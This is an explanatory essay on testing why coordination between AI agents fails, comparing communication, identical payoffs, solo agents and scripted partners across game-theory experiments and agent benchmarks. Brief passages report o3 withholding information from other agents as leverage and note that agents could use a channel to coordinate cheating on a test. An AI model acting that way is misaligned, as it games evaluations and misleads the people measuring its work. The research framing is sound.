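Players may also understand each other but fail to carry out what they agreed. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, 59% of conversations about clashing requests and 74% of those about complementary ones reached a concrete agreement. Agents often tried to keep these agreements but failed. Some changed variable names or quotation marks, which caused clashes when the software merged the code. In some pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. If the result improves when software carries out the agreed changes exactly, the agents' execution was at fault.

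When cooperation is risky, talk can change a player's beliefs without changing her choice. In the first stag hunt, suppose that talk raises Artemis's confidence in Calliope from 50% to 80%. She still chases rabbits, which earn 7.8 on average against 7.2 for stag, so an experimenter who sees only her choice will think that talk did nothing. If a hunter left alone with the stag earned 5 instead of 0, rabbits would still be better at 50% confidence, by 7.5 to 7. At 80%, stag would be better, by 8.2 to 7.8, so Artemis would switch and the experimenter would see the effect of talk.

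Players may also coordinate so well in the silent arm that communication has little to improve. Lowe and colleagues trained networks on a battle of the sexes with fixed payoffs of 2 and 1. The agents never learned to signal, but they earned 1.5 on average, which is what players earn if they always meet, equally often at each place. They had adapted to each other during training, so a channel had nothing to add. Communication can also change little when players are too weak to do the task even without a partner. Qwen3 30B managed only 6.3% of the CooperBench tasks when one agent built both features, so better coordination between two copies could hardly have raised its score.

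Talk can also fail because the channel is too narrow. *CollabSim* (2026) found that agents cooperated less when their communication was limited, and that they did not reliably use the communication they had left for the most important exchanges. What players say matters too. In *MECoBench* (2026), where agents move objects around simulated spaces, concrete requests to grab, check or place something helped most. Dividing up rooms or subtasks helped only slightly when agents worked in parallel, and made things worse when they worked in sequence. A menu that lets agents claim an area but not ask for a specific action may therefore show no benefit.

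### A job that belongs to nobody

Talk may also fail because every member of a team assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The coders could not message each other. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible.

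The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. Teams scored well below a single agent, by 59 percentage points for the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The agents had no competing goals, so a conflict of interest probably doesn't explain the gap. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five models with about 30 runs of each.

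| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 points | No |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | Yes |
| One coder responsible for safety | 26.4 points | Yes |
| Specification and responsible coder | 31.8 points | Yes |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | Yes |

Srinivasan and colleagues rightly conclude that group chat does not reliably help, but it would be wrong to say that it has no effect. Its estimated gain is half the single agent's advantage and almost as large as the significant gain from the written specification.

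A language model read the transcripts to find out what the teams had done differently. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the assembled program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the gain from group chat shrank from 12.5 to 3.2. Chat therefore seems to have helped mainly when it led an agent to do the checking. On a second task, recommending news articles, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

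If a channel fails, an experimenter can therefore try making one agent responsible for the joint result. An improvement would suggest that the team lacked a clear division of duties. But Srinivasan and colleagues also let the responsible coder change anyone's files. Someone with that power could override a teammate who wanted something else, so in a team with differing goals the improvement would not rule out conflict. (The safety score isn't a joint payoff either, since catching more patients cost more money.)

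### Too few runs to detect an effect

Often an experiment is simply too small. Suppose 40% of pairs coordinate without talk and 55% would with it. If *m* is the average of the two rates *p* and *q*, the number of pairs needed in each arm for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

[1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*q* − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.40 and *q* = 0.55, this gives 173 pairs per arm. Some studies of language-model agents, such as El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, run 20 games per arm. With that many games, the chance of detecting this improvement is only about 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, talk would have to raise coordination from 40% to about 82%.

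Suppose such an experiment finds 8 successes in 20 silent games and 11 in 20 games with talk. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 46, so the experimenter has learned very little about whether talk works.

Mediratta and colleagues' results show the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 26% of 50 clashing pairs of requests when the agents only knew about each other, 20% when they could also send messages, and 22% when they had to use the message channel at set checkpoints. None of the differences was significant. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding software, each tested on 85 clashing pairs, averaged 19%, 24% and 27% in the same three conditions. These gains were significant when the researchers pooled the six combinations. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27% takes about 430 independent pairs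 per condition, although testing the same tasks in both conditions, as the researchers did, can reduce this number.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A large experiment can show that any effect of added communication is too small to matter, which is more informative than failing to find an effect. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. An equivalence test then checks separately whether the effect is below the positive margin and whether it is above the negative margin. If both tests are significant, the experimenter can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

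On CooperBench, GPT-5's two arms are equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points. It succeeded 27.9% of the time in both, and with 652 tasks in each arm, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.1 to +4.1 points. The results do not establish equivalence for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose interval runs from −5.4 to +2.6 points, because communication might have lowered its success rate by slightly more than the margin. But the results rule out a gain of 5 points for all five models.

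Whether 5 points is a sensible margin depends on how much communication could have helped. A single GPT-5 agent did about 20 points better than two without a channel, so communication closed at most a fifth of that gap. These intervals treat every run as independent. The true intervals would tend to be narrower because both arms used the same tasks, but wider because many tasks shared a feature.

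Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If 40% of pairs coordinate in each arm, the experimenter needs about 183 pairs per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 15 percentage points, and about 1,645 for 5 points. With 8 successes in 20 games per arm, the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 25 points on either side of zero.

### When a null result is informative

Even a precise null result doesn't show why talk failed. The experimenter also needs evidence that the same agents can use the same channel when their interests agree. The most direct way to get it is to have them play a game without conflict, such as a stag hunt, in which they fall well short of the best outcome when they can't communicate. If talk closes most of that gap but has no worthwhile effect in the game of interest, the failure is much less likely to be due to an unread channel, an unsuitable message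 format or a general habit of babbling.

The two games should be about equally difficult and risky. An agent that can use a message to agree on "stag" may still be unable to use one to agree on a program's design. In CooperBench, the drop in clashing edits shows only that agents received messages and used them to decide where to work. A better comparison would use tasks of the same kind that need agreement on just one name or default setting.

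How much more an experimenter should suspect conflict after a null result depends on how likely each cause was beforehand. The small effect Duffy and Feltovich found in chicken is fairly informative because the same students had coordinated much better with the same kind of announcements in a stag hunt, which made causes other than conflict less likely.

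## When added communication lowers joint payoffs

Adding a communication channel can leave players worse off. Talk may help groups fight each other harder, reveal to a player that a rival is safe to exploit, or let players agree not to carry out a threat that had kept them cooperating.

### Talk inside rival groups

In *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) had two groups of three compete for a prize. In each of 30 rounds, every player received 60 francs of laboratory money and chose how much to spend on effort. A group's strength was the lowest effort among its members, and its chance of winning was its share of the two groups' combined strength. Each member of the winning group earned 60 francs, and all players paid for their effort whether or not their group won.

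Effort only affects which group wins the prize. If all six players spend nothing, each group wins half the time and each player earns an average of 30 on top of the initial 60. If all six spend 15, the odds are the same but that average falls to 15.

Without communication, any common effort between 0 and 15 is an equilibrium. A player whose teammates spend 5 gains nothing by spending 10, because only the lowest effort in the group counts. A group can therefore raise its strength only if all three members spend more together, which communication lets them agree to do. Against a rival group with strength 5, they do best by each spending √(60 × 5) − 5, or about 12. If the rivals can communicate too, they also raise their spending, and the only equilibrium left is for everyone to spend 15.

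A follow-up by Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, added sessions in which only one of the two groups could chat. The table gives averages per player per round. Wasted effort is the amount by which a player's effort exceeded the lowest effort in the group.

| Who could talk to their teammates | Effort | Wasted effort | Expected earnings |
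|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.18 | 2.89 | 18.82 |
| Both groups | 20.13 | 1.27 | 9.87 |
| One group: the group that talked | 13.99 | 0.43 | 22.71 |
| One group: its silent rival | 11.30 | 2.45 | 12.01 |

When both groups could talk, waste fell by more than half, but earnings fell by almost half. An experimenter who measured only how well teammates matched each other would have judged communication a success.

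The talking groups also spent more than the 15 that theory predicts, so money was probably not their only motive. When both groups could talk, players urged each other to raise effort and try to win in 33% of chats, and to hold back in 23%. One player wrote that "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning". Effort was higher after messages urging more effort and lower after messages urging restraint, though a group already set on fighting would write more messages urging effort anyway.

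When only one group could talk, its members earned 3.89 more than players in contests where neither group could, but the difference was not significant. Their rivals earned significantly less than those players, by 6.81.

Seventy-two other participants played ten silent rounds, voted on whether to open a chat for their own group, and voted again ten rounds later. The chat opened only if all three members agreed. Sixty-five participants voted yes the first time and 68 the second. Cason and colleagues compare this choice to a prisoner's dilemma, because in theory a group never loses by opening its own chat. The earnings in the table look more like a game of chicken. Against a rival that talked, a group earned 12.01 by staying silent and 9.87 by talking, although that difference is far from significant (*p* = 0.60). So money alone does not explain the nearly unanimous votes, and the fact that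 players want a chat is poor evidence that it helps them.

The effect on payoffs depends on who talks to whom. When the 2012 experiment let the rival groups talk to each other, competition became less destructive and payoffs rose. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, a review of such experiments, reports that talk between groups also reduces conflict in contests where a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts. He warns that in these contests, anything that improves cooperation within a group intensifies competition between groups.

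### More cooperation, lower earnings

Madmoun and Lahlou report a game in which communication made language models cooperate more but earn less. Four models each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and could contribute some to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each player could then spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent took three from its target.

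Under these rules, a player who keeps everything earns 200 over the game, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. Average earnings before punishment are therefore 200 plus 120 times the share of tokens contributed. With a multiplier of 4, they are 200 plus 600 times that share. The difference between average earnings before punishment and reported earnings should be the group's average loss to punishment.

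| Multiplier | Channel | Share contributed | Earnings before punishment | Reported earnings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 257.6 | 184.4 | 73.2 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 285.2 | 127.5 | 157.7 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 530.0 | 457.9 | 72.1 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 800.0 | 480.0 | 320.0 |

Madmoun and Lahlou say the drop at 1.6 happened because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation cannot explain the drop, because for a given total contribution a free rider gains exactly what the contributors lose, so the average stays the same. Punishment could explain it if the losses from punishment more than doubled.

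The last row casts doubt on that too. With a multiplier of 4, each contributed token returns one token to its giver and one to each of the others, so players lose nothing by contributing and the conflict disappears. Madmoun and Lahlou describe the outcome with talk as optimal, but players who all contribute everything should earn 800 over ten rounds. They would earn 480 over six. GPT-4o and o1-preview, which Madmoun and Lahlou also tested with this multiplier, earned exactly 480.0 with talk as well.

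If the games with talk lasted six rounds, the result at 1.6 reverses, and earnings would have risen with talk from 18.4 tokens a round to 21.3. Contributions of 71% would have brought in 171.1 tokens before punishment. The gap to the reported 127.5 would then be 7.3 tokens a round, the same as in the silent games. The six-round length is inferred from the arithmetic, and Madmoun and Lahlou state that the game had ten rounds. But assuming six rounds accounts for both oddities, so until someone checks the game logs, this result is weak evidence that talk did harm.

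The proposed mechanism could still operate elsewhere. Players can punish each other for breaking promises, and a group that punishes heavily can spend more on punishment than it gains in contributions. Experimenters should therefore record contributions, punishment and earnings separately for each round.

### Removing a useful doubt

Ellingsen and Östling show that communication can lower average payoffs in mixed-motive games where players do well without reaching an equilibrium. One example is the chicken game used earlier to explain private advice, in which each country earns 6 if both refrain and 0 if both mobilise. If only one mobilises, it earns 7 and the other earns 2.

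Take two countries at level 1 of the level-*k* model, each of which expects its rival to act at random.

- **Silence.** Refraining earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average and mobilising earns 3.5, so both refrain. Each earns 6.
- **One speaker.** The speaker still plans to refrain and says so. The listener believes it and mobilises. They earn 2 and 7, an average of 4.5.
- **Two speakers.** Each announces something at random, as in the stag hunt, and then responds to the other's message. If both promise restraint, both mobilise and earn 0. If both threaten, both refrain and earn 6. If the announcements differ, the average is 4.5. All four pairs of announcements are equally likely, so the overall average is 3.75.

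With a third of the players at each of levels one, two and three, the average payoff is 4.67 without communication, 4.5 with one speaker and 4.08 with two.

Without communication, each country was cautious because it was unsure what its rival would do. A promise of restraint removes that doubt and, with it, the reason for caution. Communication does harm only if listeners exploit such promises, and most listeners in Duffy and Feltovich's chicken experiment did not.

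### Reopening an agreement

Talk in the middle of an interaction can undo an agreement made at the start. Suppose Artemis and Calliope play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once and then the first stag hunt once. They agree to cooperate in the dilemma and then hunt stag, but to chase rabbits if either defects. Keeping the agreement earns each 2 + 9 = 11, while a defector gets 3 + 7 = 10, so the threat deters defection.

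Suppose they can talk again between the two games. If Artemis has defected, she can point out that they would each get 2 more from hunting stag than from chasing rabbits, and Calliope has every reason to agree. But if both expect this conversation, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 + 9 = 12, so both defect and end up with 1 + 9 = 10 each. The second conversation benefits both of them when it happens, but expecting it lowers each player's total payoff by 1.

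Experiments disagree about whether people behave like this. In a two-stage game, Andersson and Wengström (*Credible Communication and Cooperation*, 2012) found that talk beforehand raised cooperation significantly only when players could not talk again between the stages. In a game where cooperation also relied on the threat of punishment, Cooper and Kühn (*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, 2014) found that the chance to renegotiate helped players collude. Injured players may not forgive as readily as the argument assumes. When a breakdown occurs late in a long interaction, it is therefore worth testing both a channel that closes after the first stage and one that stays open.

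### Whose payoffs count

Whether talk lowers joint payoffs also depends on whose payoffs are counted. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops, and cooperating means charging a high price. If talk moves them from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, their joint earnings rise from 2 to 4. If the higher prices cost their customers 5, the shops and customers together are 3 worse off. A researcher who counted only the shops' earnings would conclude that talk had solved a coordination problem.

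Moellers, Normann and Snyder tested whether letting a supplier chat with the firms it sold to would help them monopolise a market. Monopoly would be a coordination success for these firms, but their customers would pay higher prices.

Whether extra effort is good or bad depends on the setting. Sutter and Strassmair (2009), in *Communication, Cooperation and Collusion in Team Tournaments*, found that talk within teams raised effort and talk between rival teams lowered it, much as in the contest described above. Higher effort increased payoffs and efficiency in their tournament, but it was wasted in the contest. Rivals in both settings would welcome an agreement to try less hard, but an employer who had set up a tournament to get more work done would be worse off.

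AI agents could also use a channel to tell each other how to cheat on a test. If the experimenter scores the agents by that test, the channel will seem to have improved their work.

It is best to list the affected parties before the test and to report separate totals for the players who could talk, the players who could not, and outsiders.

### What a fall reveals about the original breakdown

A clear fall in payoffs usually shows that players read the messages and acted on them, which a null result cannot show. But the fall may instead come from how the experimenter described the channel, as when El Mir and colleagues told agents that some messages were hidden.

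Joint payoffs can fall even when the players who talk have no conflict of interest with one another. Teammates in the contest had identical payoffs. In silence they wasted effort because they could not predict one another, and talking largely solved that problem. Their conflict was with the other group, and poor coordination within the teams had limited it. An experimenter can separate the two problems by letting players talk within groups in one arm and between groups in another. If talk within groups lowers payoffs and talk between groups raises them, strategic uncertainty was limiting each team, and the rivals had a common interest in fighting less but no way to agree on it.

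In a two-player game, listeners' responses to friendly messages are better evidence of why joint payoffs fell than the average payoff is. If listeners exploit partners who promise restraint more often than silent partners, the players' interests conflict, and doubt about what the other would do had been protecting them. In a stag hunt, a listener who believes a promise to hunt stag gains by joining the hunt, so a fall in joint payoffs more likely means that the players distrusted or misunderstood the messages.

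## Combining the communication test with tests of competence and incentives

If talk doesn't repair a breakdown, and the experimenter has checked that the players read each other's messages, the players may want different things or be unable to do what the joint outcome requires. More talk will rarely distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter can learn more by paying all the players identically, or by having software do part of the job or play one of the partners.

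### Comparing one agent with two

The simplest test of ability is to give one agent the whole job, as in CooperBench. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney et al., 2026) did this with 32 language models and small mazes. Each model worked alone, then with a copy of itself. Each copy saw about half the cells, and the two had to agree on every move. About half the models solved nearly every maze alone, but almost all of them did markedly worse in pairs. In some pairs, the agents listed coordinates in different orders, so the coordinates one agent gave for a cell on the path referred to a wall for the other.

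A pair of agents is at a disadvantage both because its information is split and because its members have to communicate. Davidson and colleagues separated these effects by also testing one agent that had both half-maps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the same three-way comparison in *The Collaboration Tax*, using 11 models and 32 kinds of puzzle scored from 0 to 1.

| Puzzles | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
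|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On the spatial puzzles, splitting the information lowered a single agent's score by 0.049, and adding a partner lowered it by a further 0.273. Working together accounts for 85% of the loss, and for 80% to 86% across the three families. When Sun and colleagues told agents to cite the source of each fact, question their partner, combine both views and recheck the answer, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval 24% to 52%). The average score rose by 0.079 in the main table but by only 0.037 in an appendix, so the true share recovered may be lower.

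*TeamGym* (2026) uses a similar comparison to separate two skills. One agent first receives all the key facts, then a team receives the same facts divided among its members, and finally the members have to find their facts in longer documents. The drop in success from the first condition to the second measures how badly the members share information, and the drop from the second to the third measures how badly they find it. Both drops were substantial in all four domains.

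Testing an agent alone can also help show when the message format is causing the failure. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano working alone solved more than 85% of mazes when it saw the full maze, but agents that could send each other unrestricted messages solved almost none. Agents did better when they exchanged probabilities.

An agent that solves a puzzle alone may still be unable to explain it to a partner or keep to a joint plan, so passing a solo test rules out only some kinds of incapacity.

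### Making the payoffs identical

To remove conflicting interests, the experimenter can pay every player the group's total. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player then gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears.

The same change also affects games in which uncertainty was the problem. In the first stag hunt, each hunter would get 18 if both hunt stag, 14 if both chase rabbits and 8 if they choose differently. Artemis should then hunt stag if she thinks the probability that Calliope will do so is above 3/8, instead of 7/8. Identical payoffs make hunting stag much less risky, so better coordination after the change doesn't prove that the hunters' interests conflicted.

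In battle of the sexes, Pat and Chris would each get 4 wherever they met, but they still wouldn't know where to go. If each chose at random, they would meet half the time. This may be especially hard for copies of one language model, since *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports that they tend to make the same choice in games where they need to take different roles.

People may also keep failing to coordinate after their payoffs improve. Brandts and Cooper, in *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, studied managers trying to lead a group out of persistently low effort. Communication worked better than changing the incentives, and the most effective messages asked for high effort, pointed out the mutual benefit and implied that the employees were well paid. An experimenter who aligns payoffs should therefore keep letting participants communicate and make sure they all know about the change.

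#### Varying how far goals clash

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, varied the conflict between two agents step by step. The agents bought resources such as wood and stone from a common stock to complete private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, both earned nothing. Each game lasted four rounds.

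The compatibility ratio is the best possible joint reward divided by the sum of the most each agent could earn if only its own reward mattered. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best outcome at once. The table shows the joint reward as a share of the best possible joint reward, averaged over three models that each played a copy of itself.

| Compatibility ratio | Without talk | With talk |
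|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Talk helped at every level, so the agents had lacked information about each other. Even with talk, pairs with sharply clashing goals fell 37 points short of the best result, while pairs with compatible goals fell 13 points short. Conflict may therefore explain about 24 of the 37 points, though this split is approximate because changing the ratio also changes the puzzle.

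Even with compatible goals, pairs missed the best allocation in about 30% of rounds. To see whether hidden information was the reason, Yao and colleagues paired GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash and showed each model both agents' projects. Over all three ratios, the models' joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but they reached the best allocation no more often (50.0% of rounds, against 52.9% with hidden information). They tended to settle on an early plan and keep to it.

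Yao and colleagues conclude that neither reasoning ability nor missing information explains the gap, and that the agents struggle to form and keep joint plans. The evidence on reasoning ability is a little weaker than it sounds, because one success doesn't show that a model would solve the same puzzle reliably. They used only puzzles that every model had solved alone at the first attempt, with full information. Each agent also kept its own reward, so some broken agreements may have been selfish. Yao and colleagues leave that question to future work, and a condition that rewarded each agent with the joint total would help to answer it.

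### Replacing a partner or part of the task

Scripted partners can help separate confusion from cooperation. In the experiment with people reported in Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, some participants contributed to a common pot in a group whose other members were all computers. Contributing couldn't be kindness or an attempt to win anyone's trust, so it was probably confusion. According to *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion* (2011), a later paper on the same experiment, these participants contributed 28.6% of their money, compared with 52.8% in groups of people. On these figures, confusion could account for more than half of what looked like cooperation.

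A predictable partner can also reveal when a player fails to act on a correct belief. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played battle of the sexes against a program that alternated between the two options. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the program's next move correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't change its own choices to match. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method still works. Players may doubt the partner as much as they would a person unless the experimenter tells them that it is a program and what it will do.

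Replacing only part of a conversation can show which part fails. When Davidson and colleagues had o3 write just the opening message for two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, the pair did much better, although o3 had seen only half the maze. The message set out a clear coordinate system. Bringing o3 in later helped less, because by then it tended to imitate the weaker model's vague style.

#### Automating requests and answers

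Yadav and colleagues replaced each half of an exchange in turn in the game mentioned at the start. In that game, ten copies of a model needed information from one another. Each agent always had two tasks, each worth $10,000 and requiring four pieces of information. A public directory showed who held what, and agents could send unlimited messages.

In one arm, software requested every missing piece of information and agents only had to answer. A poor result suggests that they withheld information. In the arm described at the start, software did the answering and agents only had to ask and submit their work. A poor result suggests that they lacked the ability to do these things. Two other arms left both asking and answering to the agents but changed their instructions or incentives. One gave them a protocol that told them to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks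 at once. The other paid a sender $1,000 for each piece shared, which is 10% of a task's value. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of what a perfect program achieved.

| Model | No help | Requests automated | Answers automated | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
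| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but asked for information badly, while o3 asked well but did not share. o3's private notes support this reading of its behavior, since 39% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

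The case of o3-mini is less clear. Automating its requests cut its output from 50% to 17%, but only 0.1% of its notes contained that kind of language. Agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95%. The automated requests may have overwhelmed them. If so, this arm made the task harder as well as testing willingness to share.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the protocol roughly doubles the output of models limited by competence and that the bonus raises the output of models limited by cooperation. The result for o3 fits, because the bonus nearly tripled its output. But the protocol produced its largest proportional gain in GPT-5 mini, doubling the output of a model that their own test had classed as limited by cooperation. The protocol told agents to share as well as to ask, so it could have fixed either problem. An improvement under the protocol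 is therefore weaker evidence of the cause than results from the two automated arms, which each replace one job.

### A worked diagnosis with invented numbers

An experimenter can use Bayes' rule to combine these tests. Assume for now that a breakdown has only one cause. Before any test, the chance that the cause is strategic uncertainty is 0.4, conflicting interests 0.3 and incapacity 0.3 (all probabilities here are invented). Talk would fail to help 10% of the time if the cause were uncertainty, 80% if it were conflict and 90% if it were incapacity.

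The experimenter opens a communication channel, and coordination does not improve. Multiplying the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of failure under that explanation gives 0.04, 0.24 and 0.27. Dividing these by their sum, 0.55, gives the new probabilities. The experimenter then makes the payoffs identical, keeping the channel open, and coordination still fails. The experimenter repeats the calculation, starting from the new probabilities and using the chance of this second failure under each explanation.

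| | Uncertainty | Conflict | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance that talk fails | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After talk fails | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Chance that failure persists with identical payoffs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After failure persists | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

If players still fail to coordinate after talking, uncertainty is almost ruled out as the cause. But talking hardly separates conflicting incentives from lack of competence, because it fails about equally often under both. Giving the players identical payoffs separates these two causes well. If the players had succeeded once their payoffs matched, the probability of conflict would have been 0.82, against 0.08 and 0.10 for the other two causes.

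#### If the assumed rates are wrong

The next table repeats the final step with different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Uncertainty | Conflict | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Talk fails half the time under uncertainty | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Under conflict, failure persists half the time with identical payoffs | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Both of these | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

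Both changes are realistic. Mediratta and colleagues' coding agents left a third of their messages unread, so communication can easily fail between agents that lack only information. Even when it earned a bonus for sharing, o3 reached only 49% of the maximum.

The calculation also treats the two tests as independent once the cause is known. That may be wrong, since players who ignored their partner's messages may also ignore the news about their payoffs. If uncertain players who were not helped by talking stayed stuck 90% of the time after the payoffs changed, the final probabilities would be 0.12, 0.08 and 0.80.

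It is better to estimate the rates than to guess them. The experimenter can do this by running the same agents on games of known difficulty. Rates from other models are a poor substitute. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports on 25 models that played 38 games against each other and against fixed programs. Their coordination scores were all between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Game length also matters. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten and never in the last, so a one-round test could give a very different estimate from a longer one.

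#### If there are several causes

A breakdown can have more than one cause. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.3 for uncertainty alone, 0.2 for conflict alone, 0.2 for incapacity alone and 0.3 for conflict and incapacity together. When conflict and incapacity are both present, talk helps only if it overcomes both, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Making the payoffs identical repairs such a breakdown 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time.

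After the same two failures, the probabilities are 0.03 for uncertainty, 0.03 for conflict alone, 0.35 for incapacity alone and 0.58 for both together. Incapacity is almost certainly involved, as before, but the probability that conflict is involved is now 0.62 instead of 0.08. Incapacity alone is enough to keep the players failing, so their failure with identical payoffs is little evidence of whether they also disagree.

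To test whether conflict is present as well as incapacity, the experimenter can restore the original payoffs and let software do the part the players cannot manage. Suppose players then still fail 50% of the time under uncertainty, 10% under incapacity alone and 90% whenever conflict is present. If they fail, the probability that both incapacity and conflict are present rises to 0.86. If they succeed, the probability of incapacity alone is 0.80.

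### Which arms to run first

With the first set of invented numbers, an evaluator who names the most likely cause would be right 40% of the time without any test. Testing talk raises this to 63%, whereas testing identical payoffs instead raises it only to 54%. Running both raises it to 82%, and the payoff test adds nothing when talk has already repaired the breakdown, because uncertainty remains the best guess either way. A sensible order is therefore:

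1. **One agent with the whole task.** This is cheap because it needs no conversation. If the agent fails, the evaluator should simplify the task or change the model before testing pairs. If the information is normally split, one agent should also try the task with all the separate parts.
2. **The same agents with and without a channel.** If talk closes most of the gap, the evaluator can stop, apart from the placebo arms that check whether the content of the messages mattered.
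3. **Identical payoffs with the channel open.** This comes next if talk changed little. If the players now succeed, conflict is the likely cause, though costly signals or a mediator may show that they were only distrustful.
4. **A scripted partner or an automated part of the task.** This shows which skill is missing if failure persists.
5. **The original payoffs with the same automated help.** This shows whether conflict remains once the players can do the job.

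Agents in working systems usually already have a communication channel, so in the second step the evaluator removes it. The prompt must no longer mention the channel, or agents may wait for replies that never come. The evaluator also has to close other routes for exchanging information, such as shared files.

Removing the channel shows how much the messages helped, but not why the agents were failing while they could talk. If results get worse, the messages were useful and something else caused the remaining failures, so the evaluator should still test the agents with identical payoffs. If nothing changes, this is the same null result as adding a channel and seeing no effect.

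Coordination is worth scoring separately from overall success. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication lowered the coordination scores of two models more than removing memory or reducing reasoning did. Scores for general progress changed much less, from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma 4. Clashing edits in CooperBench also changed in a way that the success rate did not show.

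Long conversations use up a budget quickly, because each agent rereads everything before it replies. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an agent rereads an average of *K*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens (the units of text that models process) before each reply in a conversation of *T* messages with *K* tokens each. With 200-token messages, agents read about 9,000 tokens in a ten-message conversation and 245,000 in a fifty-message one, so five times as many messages means about 27 times as much reading. If ten messages are enough for the task, capping conversations at that length leaves money for many more runs.

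An evaluator with a small budget should reduce the number of arms rather than the number of pairs in each. In the earlier example, detecting a 15-point rise took 173 pairs per arm, so 700 paired runs are enough for four arms. Splitting the same runs across ten arms would leave 70 pairs in each, too few to detect that difference reliably.
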